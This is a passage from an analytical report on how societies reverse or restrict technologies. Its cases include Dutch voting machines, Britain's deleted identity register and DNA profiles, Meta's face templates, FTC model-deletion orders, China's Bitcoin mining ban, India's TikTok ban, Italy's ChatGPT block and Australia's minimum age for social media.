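Perhaps most importantly, nobody could gain an advantage by keeping the machines. A country that counts its votes by hand loses nothing to a neighbour that uses machines, whereas a company that gives up a useful database may lose customers to one that keeps it. All the parties in an election also use the same ballots. The suppliers lost business, and Sdu fought back in court, but Nedap agreed to take back its Dutch machines for disposal.

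Like the Netherlands, the United States had paper ballots as a substitute and had seen public demonstrations, but it had no single certificate to revoke. States make the laws on voting equipment, as PolitiFact explains, and most of the purchases were local. This plausibly explains why the change has taken about twenty years in the United States, compared with two in the Netherlands.

India and Brazil are harder to explain, because both have central election authorities yet kept their machines. India has used electronic machines in general elections nationwide since 2004, and Brazil has used them in all its elections since 2000. Researchers have shown faults in both countries' machines. Gonggrijp took part in a study of an Indian machine in 2010, after which the police arrested his Indian colleague Hari Prasad and questioned him about where the machine had come from. In Brazil, researchers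 invited to a public test in 2012 recovered the order in which people had voted. The authorities treated these faults as problems to repair or dispute.

One difference was the countries' experience with paper ballots. The Dutch remembered paper elections as slow but honest. In India, gangs had sometimes seized polling stations and stuffed the boxes, so the machines were designed to accept only a few votes a minute. In Brazil's legislative elections, voters had to write down a candidate's name or number, and many spoiled their ballots. The machine shows them a photograph of the candidate. In India and Brazil, returning to paper would have revived problems that the machines had been bought to solve.

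India kept its electronic voting machines but added printers, which show each voter a slip of paper before it drops into a sealed box. Every polling station had them by the 2019 general election, though officials routinely compare the slips with the electronic count for only a small sample of machines. In April 2024 the Supreme Court refused to order a return to paper ballots. Brazil rejected the printers in August 2021, when a constitutional amendment to require them won 229 votes to 218 in the lower house, short of the 308 it needed. President Jair Bolsonaro had promoted the amendment while claiming without evidence that the existing system was open to fraud, which made it hard to discuss verification separately from his attacks on the elections.

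A certificate and a single buyer therefore make it easy for the authorities to withdraw a technology if they want to, but can also help them protect it. The Dutch ministry defended its machines too, until the radio leak, the lawsuit and the commissions made this difficult.

### How complete the reversal was

The Dutch case meets all four conditions. Almost every voter used the machines, and local authorities still valued them. The government's proposal to keep machines for counting suggests that administrative demand remained. In 2013 another official commission recommended electronic printing and counting, but the government never introduced them. The machines were not becoming obsolete either, since neighbouring Belgium still uses electronic voting in Flanders and Brussels. The fall in use has lasted more than eighteen years.

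The second condition is the weakest point, because voters had little to lose. They used the machine for a minute or two every year or so, and a pencil served them nearly as well, so giving it up was much easier than giving up something people use every day. The American case is an even weaker example of reversal, because paperless machines never served a majority there, many were due for replacement, and ballot-marking devices kept much of what officials had liked about them.

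Dutch poll workers count the ballots by hand, but officials have continued to use software to add up the results from different places, a step that voters don't see. Before 2007 this software was scrutinised even less than the voting machines. The 1997 rules did not cover it, and in 1999 some local authorities reportedly wrote their own. In early 2017 the interior minister ordered officials to add up the results by hand after reports that the software was insecure, but they later went back to using software.

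This is less dangerous than a paperless machine, as long as polling stations publish their own totals. Anyone can then redo the addition, and if a station's total is in doubt, officials can recount the paper. Software can still endanger the secrecy of the vote. In Georgia, according to Gibson, the Princeton researcher Max Springer used public records and about $20 worth of AI services to work out the order of nearly all in-person ballots in the counties he studied. With one more public record, he could match some ballots to named voters. Researchers reported the flaw in 2022 and the supplier issued a fix in 2023, but Georgia said it had made no significant software updates since 2019.

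Neither the Netherlands nor Germany has returned electronic voting machines to polling stations since 2020. In the United States, recent disputes have been about how much further to move towards paper. In May 2026 Georgia's election board voted 4–1 against requiring counties to replace touchscreens with ballots marked by hand, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *State Election Board rejects paper ballots amid looming voting mess* (2026). Georgia's scanners count a printed code that voters can't read, and the legislature had set a July deadline for ending this. In June the legislature postponed the change until 2028, according to Verified Voting's *Voting Equipment News*.

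Even Louisiana is trying to move away from paperless voting. In October 2026 it invited suppliers to offer a system that officials can audit, according to KEDM's *Procurement Solicitation issued for new voting system network* (2026). WBRZ's *Louisiana moves closer to choosing new voting machines* (2026) reports that two earlier attempts to replace the machines failed and that some machines still in use are about 35 years old.

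## Databases and automated systems shut down and deleted

Deleting a database is harder to verify than scrapping a voting machine, because a copy of the data works as well as the original and may fit on a single disk. Dutch officials knew how many voting machines they had, but an inspector who watches someone shred a disk knows only that this disk is gone. To be confident that the data are gone too, the inspector needs a reliable list of everywhere they were stored, including backups, and of anything other people copied or built from them.

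Sweden's Data Act let the state confiscate illegal registers, but the best-documented deletion under the act, in 1986, removed only the key linking Project Metropolitan's data to people's names. Governments and companies have since deleted far larger collections, but they often kept the means to rebuild them or found another way to serve the same purpose.

### Britain's identity register and its successors

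The British government began issuing identity cards to its citizens in 2009, under a 2006 law. The cards were linked to the National Identity Register, a central database of personal details and fingerprints that was meant to cover millions of people. The coalition government that took office in 2010 had promised to abolish both. By then the scheme had produced fewer than 15,000 cards, according to *Managing digital identity* (2026), a review by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog.

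The *Identity Documents Act 2010* gave the home secretary two months to destroy all the information in the National Identity Register. The Home Office's *National identity register destroyed as government consigns ID card scheme to history* describes how Damian Green, a Home Office minister, went to an industrial site in Essex on 10 February 2011 to shred the last of about 500 hard disks. Contractors had also wiped and shredded 100 backup tapes. There was about one disk for every 30 cardholders, which suggests the register was meant to become much larger.

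Green placed the contractors' certificates of destruction in the House of Commons library that March, with a note on how they had done the work. The certificates are good evidence that the disks no longer exist, but weaker evidence that nobody kept a copy, since they came from the firms that did the job. Green told parliament that decommissioning the systems and destroying the data cost £375,000, or about £25 per cardholder (*National Identity Register and ID Card Cancellations*, 2011). Ending or changing the suppliers' contracts cost another £2.25 million.

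*Human Rights Committee report on Identity Documents Bill* (2010), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, recommended that the government be required to destroy other information collected for the scheme as well as the register. The act as passed mentions only the register.

Some powers in the 2006 law also remained after the cards were scrapped. Before that law, an organisation could refuse to give the passport authorities information for checking an application. The 2010 act kept and widened the power to require government departments and certain credit agencies to provide such information, according to the Home Office's *Memorandum to the Home Affairs Committee* (2018). The passport office must normally delete the information after making its decision, but may keep it to help prevent or detect crime. Many foreign residents still needed a biometric permit under a separate law.

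The register does not meet the first condition for a reversal because hardly anyone was in it. Like Ireland's voting machines, it is a case of non-development, although the government had already bought the equipment. With so few people enrolled, the register was easy to delete. One ministry controlled it, few services relied on it, and the cardholders lost little more than a travel document.

Successive governments have kept trying to give people a way to prove their identity online. GOV.UK Verify, which relied on private companies to check identities, had almost 10 million accounts when it closed in 2023. It was far larger than the identity register, but its closure attracted much less attention, probably because the government was replacing it with GOV.UK One Login. By January 2026, over 13 million people had used One Login to access more than 120 services.

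In September 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a digital identity for all citizens and legal residents. Computer Weekly reported that it would contain a person's name, date of birth, nationality or residence status and photograph, and would be compulsory for proving the right to work. Nearly 3 million people signed a petition against it, according to SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026). The government then made the plan voluntary. In July 2026 the incoming prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had worked on the earlier identity cards as a junior minister, cancelled it.

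There was little to delete this time because the technical work had not started, as Dunlop and Rutter note in *Andy Burnham's ID card surprise is very unsurprising*. The government had spent about £15 million developing the policy, according to Biometric Update's *UK gov't proceeding with GOV.UK and private sector digital ID plans*, whereas the scheme would have cost an estimated £1.8 billion over three years.

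The cancellation did not affect One Login or the government's digital wallet, a phone app feature that stores official documents. *Making the government's first digital wallet a reality* (2026), a post by the Government Digital Service, reported that more than 15,000 veterans had added their identity card to the wallet by January 2026. That is about as many cards as the old scheme ever issued. Employers must still check that new staff have the right to work, and can do so digitally, according to New Vision's *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026).

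A login that people choose to use is different from a central list of the population. Still, the National Audit Office finds that the government's aims have stayed much the same since 2001, and opponents of identity cards could see all this as the old scheme under new names. One Login does not by itself connect what different departments know about a person. Officials still have to match each user to the right record in each system, where the same man may appear as "J. Smith" and "John H. Smith". Poor records now give people some of the protection that paper files gave Swedes before 1970, and people would lose that protection if the government managed to link the records.

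### Innocent people's DNA

British police had much more to lose when they had to delete the DNA profiles of innocent people. A *profile* is a short series of numbers computed from a few places in a person's DNA. Police can compare it with traces from a crime scene. From 2001, police in England and Wales could keep the profiles of acquitted people, and from 2004 they could take and keep DNA from almost anyone they arrested. By 2009, an estimated 800,000 of the 5.1 million profiles in the national database belonged to people in England and Wales without a conviction, according to *Police to destroy DNA profiles of 800,000 innocent people* (2009), a press article republished by LCCSA, a London solicitors' association.

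Two men from Sheffield challenged the practice. Police had arrested one, known as S, for attempted robbery when he was 11, and a court had acquitted him. Prosecutors had dropped a harassment case against the other, Michael Marper. In December 2008 the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously in *S and Marper v United Kingdom* that Britain had violated their right to private life. The judges objected above all that police could keep anyone's DNA indefinitely, whatever the person's age and however minor the suspected offence.

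The ruling did not lead to deletions straight away. In the year to March 2009 police added about 581,000 profiles and deleted 283 under their procedure for exceptional cases. The Labour government wanted to keep innocent people's profiles for several years. The coalition that replaced it chose rules closer to Scotland's, and parliament passed them in the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012. Police now normally have to delete the profile of someone who is not convicted, though they may first compare it with traces from unsolved crimes. If they charged the person with a serious offence, they can keep the profile for three years and ask a court for two more.

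Deleting only some of the records was harder than deleting all of them would have been, because it required knowing which people were innocent. Silicon UK reported that when the campaign group Big Brother Watch asked police forces in 2012, only three could distinguish the profiles of convicted people from those of people who had never been charged. Going through the whole database might cost up to £8 million, according to another article republished by LCCSA.

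The Home Office finished deleting the records in September 2013, a month before the new rules took effect. Brokenshire (2013), in *Protection of Freedoms Act implementation and National DNA Database annual report*, told parliament that it had removed 1,766,000 DNA profiles, including 480,000 taken from children, and 1,672,000 fingerprint records. The deleted profiles made up roughly a quarter of those in the database before the deletions began.

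The government also destroyed 7,753,000 DNA samples, including those of convicted people. A sample, such as a mouth swab, contains a person's entire genetic code, so it could reveal diseases or family relationships that a profile doesn't. Once a laboratory had produced the profile, police no longer needed the sample for routine searches. Destroying the samples also made it harder to restore innocent people's deleted profiles, because without a copy, police would have to take a new swab.

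Copies remained, at least for a while. In 2011 James Brokenshire, the minister responsible, told members of parliament that forensic laboratories stored raw results from innocent and guilty people together in batches, and that the laboratories would keep these files without names. Campaigners objected that someone might be able to link the results back to the people. The deletion figures come from the Home Office, which was also in charge of the deletions. The 2012 act provided some outside oversight by creating an independent commissioner for police use of DNA and fingerprints. The commissioner took up the post in March 2013 and published a first report, which covers the new rules on retention, the following year (Biometrics Commissioner, 2014).

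The database has since grown larger than it was before the deletions.

| End of March | Profiles of people in the database |
|---|---|
| 2012 | nearly 7 million |
| 2014 | about 5.7 million |
| 2018 | 6,196,278 |
| 2023 | 7,045,155 |
| 2024 | 7,226,795 |

The figure for 2014 is calculated from the later growth rates in *UK* (2019), a report on the database by the civil liberties group Statewatch. The total for 2024 is from the Home Office's *Forensic Information Databases annual report 2023 to 2024*. The report estimates that about 17 per cent of the profiles are duplicates, so the database covered about 6 million people. The 2024 total also includes Scottish and Northern Irish records, to which the 2012 act doesn't apply, but England and Wales account for about nine-tenths of the profiles.

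Whether this was a reversal depends on what counts as the technology. Police never stopped using DNA databases, so the act only restricted the database as a whole. But keeping innocent people's profiles indefinitely was a widespread practice that police valued, and a legal decision ended it. The change seems to have lasted, and deletion is now routine. In the year to March 2024, 146,080 profiles were removed, compared with a few hundred a year before the act.

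The police kept other information about the people whose DNA they deleted, most importantly photographs. In 2012 the High Court ruled that the Metropolitan Police could not lawfully keep pictures of innocent people under its existing policy. Yet by 2016 forces had put some 19 million custody images on a national database, many of them searchable by face recognition. In 2017 the government let people without convictions ask for their pictures to be deleted, which put the burden on them. Face recognition was a new search technology that was turning an old collection of pictures into a biometric database. This was a form of displacement, although a photograph can't do everything a DNA profile can.

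### Facebook's face templates

Facebook chose to delete an even larger biometric database. In November 2021 it announced that it would stop recognising people automatically in photos and videos and would delete more than a billion face templates. A template is a set of numbers that a computer calculates from pictures of someone's face. Facebook compared these templates with faces in new photos to suggest whom to tag. More than a third of daily users had turned the feature on, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook to shut down facial recognition system and delete data* (2021).

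*An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition* (Pesenti, 2021) explained the decision on behalf of Meta, the new name of Facebook's parent company. Pesenti wrote that Meta had to weigh the technology's benefits against growing public concern while regulators had yet to set clear rules. One benefit lost was that photo descriptions for blind users could name the people pictured. Meta was also under considerable legal pressure, which Pesenti didn't stress. Facebook had recently agreed to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit by users in Illinois, where companies need consent before collecting face data.

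Meta ordered and carried out the deletion itself, and expected to finish by the end of 2021, according to Forrester's *Facebook Shuts Down Face Recognition System On Its Platform*. The public had to take Meta's word for the result, whereas a regulator had checked the deletion when Facebook withdrew face recognition in the European Union in 2012. Ireland's data protection commissioner examined the program that deleted the templates and how Facebook had run it, and said it was satisfied. But Facebook offered face recognition to Europeans again in 2018, this time with their consent.

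A larger problem is that Facebook could have recreated the templates. It still had its users' photos, many tagged with names, and it kept DeepFace, the software that turned faces into templates. Making new ones would mainly have taken computing time. AI Business' *Facebook to shut down primary facial recognition system* (2021) reported that the company would keep using face recognition elsewhere in a limited way.

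Meta later brought face recognition back for other purposes. In October 2024 it began testing the technology to detect scam advertisements that use celebrities' pictures. When its systems flag an advertisement as a possible scam, they compare the face in it with the celebrity's profile pictures. Meta also began testing video selfies for recovering locked accounts, and in 2025 it extended both tests to Britain and the EU. It said that it deletes the face data immediately after each comparison. Press reports in 2025 said Meta was also working on face recognition for its camera glasses, which would be much closer to what people had feared from the original feature.

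The shutdown therefore ended one widespread use of face recognition, but Meta kept the ability to use the technology. It comes fairly close to reversing automatic tagging. Users could still tag a friend by hand in a few seconds, and it is hard to tell how much they missed the automatic feature.

### Orders to delete trained models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has ordered companies to delete both personal data and the software they built from it. Lawyers call this *algorithmic disgorgement* or model deletion. If a company deletes only the data, a machine-learning model trained on it still works just as well, because each example has already slightly changed the model's numerical parameters. The company usually can't remove one person's contribution from the model either, because no particular parameter stores it. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic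 Disgorgement* explains that this is why removing wrongly obtained data can mean destroying the entire model.

The FTC first used the remedy in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. The law firm Mintz (2024) quotes the order as covering algorithms or equations "that originated, in whole or in part, from" the data. But the company had gone out of business the year before, so the order came too late to change much.

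An earlier attempt to make the company delete the data had failed. In 2015 Facebook demanded that Cambridge Analytica and the researcher who had collected the data destroy it. Both benefited from keeping the data, but Facebook accepted, without an inspection, their written assurances that they had destroyed it. In 2018 journalists reported that copies still existed.

In January 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC had accused the company of misleading users about when face recognition was on and of keeping the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied this, according to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm as Penalty for Alleged Misuse*. The company had to delete those photos and any models developed with improperly obtained photos, then confirm the deletion in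 a sworn statement. Because a false statement would have been a crime, this was stronger evidence of deletion than Facebook got in 2015, though it still depended mainly on the company knowing and honestly listing what it had built.

Everalbum had by then closed the app and become Paravision, a company that sells face recognition to other businesses. Paravision said that its newest model, released in September 2020, used no data from Ever's users. The order thus destroyed old models but did not put the company out of the face recognition business. Training a replacement without the misused data takes time and money, which may deter others from misusing data, but a company that can afford to do so can regain the capability.

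By mid-2023, the FTC had required companies to delete algorithms or models in five cases, CyberScoop reported. Amazon's Ring, which makes doorbell cameras, had to delete algorithms derived from customers' videos that it had reviewed unlawfully. The settlement over Kurbo, a children's diet app owned by the company formerly called Weight Watchers, included a $1.5 million penalty and required the deletion of any models built with children's data. *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2022) notes that models were not really the issue in that case. The number of orders therefore overstates how many working systems the FTC has removed.

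*Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* describes how the remedy has also spread to cases about more than how a company got its data. In December 2023 the FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for security, after its system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. Rite Aid also had to delete the pictures and the models it had made from them, and tell other companies that had received them to do the same. Combining deletion with a ban on use closes the loophole illustrated by Paravision's new model, at least until the ban ends.

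*The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) accepts that model deletion can deter wrongdoing and stop continuing harm, but argues that it is seriously flawed because a company may lose a whole model over a small amount of illicit data, whether or not that data made any difference. Suppose that a model was trained on 10 million photos, of which 10,000 were obtained illegally. A model trained without that 0.1 per cent would probably perform almost identically, but an order to delete anything built "in part" from the illegal photos would still cover the whole model.

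This is a good objection to automatic deletion of very large models. It is less persuasive in cases like Everalbum's, where users' photos were central to the training data. A company that was only fined might also end up better off than if it had obeyed the law, because it would keep the model and its lead over more careful competitors. A court could avoid the worst results by considering how much the illegal data contributed and letting the company train a replacement before deleting the old model.

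So far the orders have mostly applied to small companies or minor products. When larger AI developers had to delete something, their main models survived. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over books it had downloaded from pirate sites. It also agreed to destroy the downloaded files, but not the models it had trained. The judge had ruled that training on books could be lawful even though building a library of pirated copies was not. A deletion order also cannot recall a model that its developer has already published for anyone to download.

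### Cancelled government systems

Governments have also dropped automated systems that make or support decisions about people. The largest survey of such cases is *Automating Public Services* (2022), by Redden, Brand, Sander and Warne for the Data Justice Lab, a research group at Cardiff University. They searched news coverage, official documents and earlier research for cancelled or paused systems, and interviewed people involved in some of the cases. They found 61 such systems in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, including ones for detecting benefit fraud, predicting crime and identifying children at risk.

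Doubt about whether the system worked was the most common reason for stopping, and played a part in about half the cases. Hackney council in London, for instance, gave up a system for predicting which families would need help because it had not brought the expected benefits. Protests, press investigations and lawsuits were also common, and several of these pressures often occurred together. A critical article might prompt an official review, which found that the system was inaccurate.

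The findings suggest that governments give up automated systems more often than one might think, but many of these cases wouldn't count as reversals. An agency that drops a tool because it doesn't work gives up nothing useful, and some of the systems had never got beyond a trial. However, an agency may call a tool ineffective to avoid admitting to discrimination or to losing an argument with campaigners, so the stated reasons may understate the effect of public pressure.

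The survey can't show how often governments cancel systems because nobody knows how many they started. It also misses systems that agencies dropped quietly, and countries where journalists and campaigners have less access to official information. An agency that cancels a system may still keep the data, and the supplier may sell the same software to someone else.

Much can remain after a government cancels a system. The Dutch government's SyRI system combined records on work, benefits, taxes and housing to identify people who might be committing fraud. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind it violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders couldn't check how the system worked. The government stopped using it and did not appeal. But in 2024 parliament passed a broader law, which critics had nicknamed "Super SyRI", on data sharing between authorities and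 some private organisations.

Australia's Robodebt scheme was much larger. It compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with their annual income from tax records, and from 2016 it sent demands for repayment with little human checking. The method was wrong for anyone with an irregular income. Someone who earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$500 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so the system would flag her for hiding income while on benefits.

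In November 2019, facing a court case it was about to lose, the government stopped relying on averaged income alone to prove a debt. The next year it promised to refund A$721 million for about 470,000 debts. The scheme had been useful to the government, which expected large savings from it, so the end of automatic averaging is more clearly a reversal than most of the survey's cases. But the welfare agency was matching its records with tax data long before Robodebt, and it continued to do so afterwards.

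## National bans and age limits on services people already use

When one country bans a popular digital service, the service usually keeps operating elsewhere, and people in that country still want it. The identity register and Robodebt were easier to end because the governments that ended them also ran them. To ban a private service, a government has to act through someone else, such as a power company, an app store or the provider itself.

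Recorded use can fall after such a ban for three reasons. Some people stop, some go to another country or switch to another product (*displacement*), and some carry on where they are, in secret or through a loophole (*circumvention*). Circumvention is worth separating from other displacement because the activity stays in the country that banned it.

### Bitcoin mining in China

Bitcoin miners use computers to compete to guess a number. The winner adds the next batch of transactions to the digital currency's shared record and earns new coins. Electricity is the main running cost, so for years miners gathered near the dams of Sichuan and the coal plants of Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia, where it was cheap.

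In May 2021 a committee of China's cabinet promised to crack down on cryptocurrency mining, citing financial risk, and the provinces began closing mines. In June, Sichuan told power companies to cut off 26 suspected mines. Controlling the electricity supply was a good way to target large sites, since a big mine uses as much power as a town and can hardly hide this from its supplier.

| Date | China's share of the world's Bitcoin computing power |
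|---|---|
| September 2019 | 76 per cent |
| April 2021 | 46 per cent |
| July and August 2021 | 0 per cent |
| September 2021 | 22 per cent |
| January 2022 | 21 per cent |
| October 2025 | 14 per cent |

All the figures except the last come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group. The last comes from Hashrate Index, a mining data service with its own methods, so the fall between 2022 and 2025 may be partly due to the change of source. The share had also dropped a long way before the ban, and the ban can't explain that earlier drop.

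The zero recorded for China was almost certainly wrong, because nobody could have dismantled the country's mines in June and rebuilt a fifth of the world's capacity by September. A miner working alone rarely wins, so most join pools that combine their machines and share the earnings. The Cambridge group asked several large pools where their members' internet connections were. It concluded that many miners had stayed in China and hidden behind foreign relay servers, then grown confident enough to use Chinese ones. Relay servers can also distort the other figures, in either direction.

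Chinese officials also searched for hidden miners. The communications authority in Jiangsu province looked for network traffic typical of mining and found it at about 4,500 internet addresses, some of them at government bodies and universities. Miners responded by spreading their machines over many small sites or buying power directly from small generators off the grid. Equipment sales also suggest that mining continued. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Canaan, a maker of mining machines, earned 30 per cent of its revenue in China in 2024, up from about 3 per cent in 2022.

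After China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, more of it at first moved abroad than continued illegally at home. The computing power used to mine Bitcoin worldwide halved within about two months, then recovered by the end of the year as miners shipped their machines abroad or foreign rivals expanded. The American share rose from 17 per cent in April 2021 to 38 per cent the following January. Kazakhstan took in so many miners that it ran short of electricity and began cutting them off. Sweden's Data Act had tried to prevent this kind of move by requiring permission to send data abroad, but China wanted the miners gone and had little reason to care where they went.

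The move probably made mining dirtier. Alex de Vries and colleagues estimated in the journal *Joule* in 2022 that renewable sources supplied about 42 per cent of Bitcoin's electricity in 2020 but only 25 per cent in August 2021, largely because miners had lost access to Chinese hydropower.

Bitcoin's design also means that the more machines a ban shuts down, the more coins a hidden miner can earn. The software issues new coins at a nearly fixed rate however many machines take part, and it makes the guessing easier when machines drop out. If half the world's machines stop, each of the others eventually earns about twice as many coins. In early July 2021 the software cut the difficulty by about 28 per cent, the largest cut in its history.

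China's share of the world's mining fell from 46 per cent in April 2021 to 14 per cent in October 2025, but the world total grew roughly sevenfold, so China's miners were doing about twice as much computing at the end of that period as at the start. They may use no more electricity than before, because newer machines make far more guesses per unit of electricity. Even so, the ban looks like a short reversal that became a restriction. It ended open, industrial mining for several years and pushed much of the business abroad, but mining in China fell only temporarily.

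### TikTok in India

India's ban on TikTok, a Chinese-owned short-video app, is the most complete of these cases. The government banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps on 29 June 2020, two weeks after 20 Indian soldiers died in a fight with Chinese troops on the disputed border. TikTok had about 200 million users in India, its largest market outside China.

India's 2020 ban stopped existing TikTok users as well as new ones, unlike an earlier attempt that relied on app stores. In April 2019 a court in Madras told the government to stop downloads of TikTok, and Apple and Google removed it from their Indian app stores for less than two weeks. This kept out new users, but the roughly 120 million Indians who already had the app could keep using it. In 2020 the government also ordered internet providers to block the service, and TikTok stopped serving Indian users, so the app no longer worked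 on their phones. Software that hides a user's location didn't help much, because TikTok reportedly also checked which country a phone's SIM card came from.

TikTok complied with India's ban partly because it hoped to return. The government made the ban permanent in January 2021, and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, then dismissed most of its more than 2,000 Indian employees. In August 2025, some people found they could open TikTok's website again, but the government denied lifting the ban.

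A video service is worth less to each user when others leave, so users had little reason to fight for the app once everyone else had gone. This made the ban easier to maintain as it took effect, the opposite of what happened with Bitcoin. Substitutes appeared quickly. Moj, an Indian app that launched within days, reported 80 million monthly users by September. Instagram began testing its own short videos, Reels, in India in July, and YouTube chose India for the first trial of Shorts that autumn. The two American companies ended up with most of the audience.

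Use of TikTok in India therefore fell from about 200 million people to almost none, and has stayed there. This meets all four conditions for a reversal if the technology is defined as TikTok itself, but not if it is defined as an endless feed of short videos chosen by software, which Indians use far more now than in 2020. The government probably wouldn't consider this a failure, because it objected to Chinese companies holding Indians' data, not to short videos. But people who had built an audience on TikTok lost it, and many from small towns reportedly never found one as large on Instagram.

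### ChatGPT in Italy

Italy lost access to ChatGPT for four weeks in the spring of 2023. The country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI, ChatGPT's American developer, to stop handling Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on such data, produced false information about people and did not check users' ages. OpenAI then blocked Italian visitors from 1 April. Because the company blocked access itself, the authority did not need to involve internet providers.

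In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used Italy's sudden block of ChatGPT to study how much programmers depended on it. They collected hourly records of the work that over 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries posted on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They compared the change in the Italians' output with the change among the others to remove influences common to both groups. Italian output fell by about 50 per cent in the first two working days and then recovered. Over the same period, Google searches for ways around the block rose significantly, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Kreitmeir and Raschky took the quick recovery as a sign that programmers had regained access to ChatGPT.

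Their own later work makes the 50 per cent figure hard to accept as a measure of ChatGPT's value. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) measures the quantity and quality of work by more than 36,000 GitHub users. Less experienced Italians produced more and better code for a short time after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Another study, *Beyond Code* (2025), finds a fall of 8.7 per cent in the first week. It covers only that week because programmers who later got round the block would make the ban's effect look smaller. All three results could be true of different people and measures, but together they fit a modest disruption better than a collapse.

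None of these studies can show how many people circumvented the ban. *Beyond Code* shows that searches for "VPN", the usual name for a service that routes a connection through another country, rose during the ban and returned to normal when it ended. But the search data covers only the population as a whole, and it measures interest in VPNs rather than their use. Programmers could also easily switch to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology too and, as the 2024 paper points out, kept working throughout the ban. Those who switched were still using a language model, perhaps one better suited to the job.

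ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after OpenAI had accepted most of the authority's conditions. OpenAI explained more clearly how it used personal data for training and gave Europeans a form to object to that use. Users had to confirm that they were adults, or at least 13 with a parent's permission. The authority still wanted a proper age check and a public information campaign. The ban served to force changes to a product, so it counts as a restriction, and its aim was far narrower than that of later proposals to ban advanced AI.

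The Italian data protection authority's order against ChatGPT worked because OpenAI wanted to do business in Italy. When the same authority acted against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, in January 2025, the company replied that Italian law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but many people could still open the website, and anyone with suitable hardware could download the model.

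### Australia's minimum age for social media

Since 10 December 2025, large social media platforms in Australia have had to take "reasonable steps" to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, listed ten platforms that it believed the law covered, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. Messaging services and online games are exempt. Parents cannot exempt their children, and neither parents nor children face any penalty. A platform that systematically fails to take these steps can be fined up to A$49.5 million.

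The law restricts accounts, so a 12-year-old may still watch YouTube without logging in. Much of the continued use is therefore legal.

The Australian government announced in January 2026 that platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Meta reported removing 1,536,000 from Facebook and Instagram in the ban's first year, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). Both figures are too large to be counts of children. Australia has only about two million people aged 10 to 15, and in an official survey just before the ban, 21.6 per cent of them had and used an Instagram account and 12.4 per cent a Facebook one. That is roughly 700,000 accounts, less than half the number Meta removed. The rest were presumably dormant accounts, duplicates, or new accounts that children opened after losing their old ones.

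The same survey, reported in the eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026), gives a better idea of what changed because researchers questioned 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the ban and again three months after it began.

| Share of children aged 10 to 15 | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4 per cent | 42.1 per cent |
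| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9 per cent | 81.5 per cent |
| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5 per cent | 52.3 per cent |
| Played online games every day | 26.4 per cent | 29.0 per cent |
| Used Pinterest, which eSafety had not listed | 16.6 per cent | 21.8 per cent |
| Agreed that most children their age use social media | 85.1 per cent | 74.0 per cent |

About a quarter of the children with accounts seem to have given them up or lost them, but few stopped using the platforms. Of every 100 children, 13 had an account before the ban and none afterwards. Ten of those 13 still used a restricted platform without an account of their own, and the other three had used none in the past four weeks. Another five of every 100 had gained an account. Children felt that they used social media as often as before.

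Messaging and games seem to have grown because children moved to them from the listed platforms. The survey can't prove this, because it had no comparison group outside Australia, its first round took place in early summer and its second in autumn, and the children were a few months older by the second round. Use of Reddit also rose, from 6.1 to 9.4 per cent, although it was one of the ten listed platforms. How often children used AI chatbots did not change significantly.

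Most children who kept an account had not needed to trick an age check. Half said that a platform had never asked them to confirm their age. For 37 per cent, an account listed them as 16 or over, and for 18 per cent, an age check had misjudged their age. Only 12 per cent had used a trick such as make-up or someone else's identity document, 11 per cent had had a parent's help, and 7 per cent had used a VPN. Children could give several answers. Weak enforcement by the platforms was therefore a bigger problem than circumvention, though circumvention would no doubt increase if the checks improved.

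#### Independent studies

*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, found no clear drop in social media use just below the age limit of 16, either in daily use or in hours. The team surveyed 436 teenagers before the ban and 408 of them about three months later. Teenagers just under and just over 16 are much alike, except that the law applies only to the younger ones, so use should be sharply lower just below the limit if the law worked.

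This null result is weaker than many headlines implied. The team had calculated that it needed about 450 participants for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in daily use from 90 to 45 per cent, so the study could easily have missed a fall of ten points. Daily use fell from 78 to 69 per cent among 14- and 15-year-olds while it rose from 80 to 89 per cent among those over 16, a possible sign of such an effect. But the groups were small and recruited partly through advertisements and the team's own mailing lists, and the team had not planned to rely on this comparison. The study is compatible with either a moderate effect on 14- and 15-year-olds or none. It does rule out most teenagers having left, since more than 85 per cent of those under 16 still used the restricted platforms.

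Getting around the ban was also more common among these teenagers than in the official survey, perhaps because they were older. Some 15 to 19 per cent had used a fake account, depending on their age group, and 9 to 29 per cent had used someone else's, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026).

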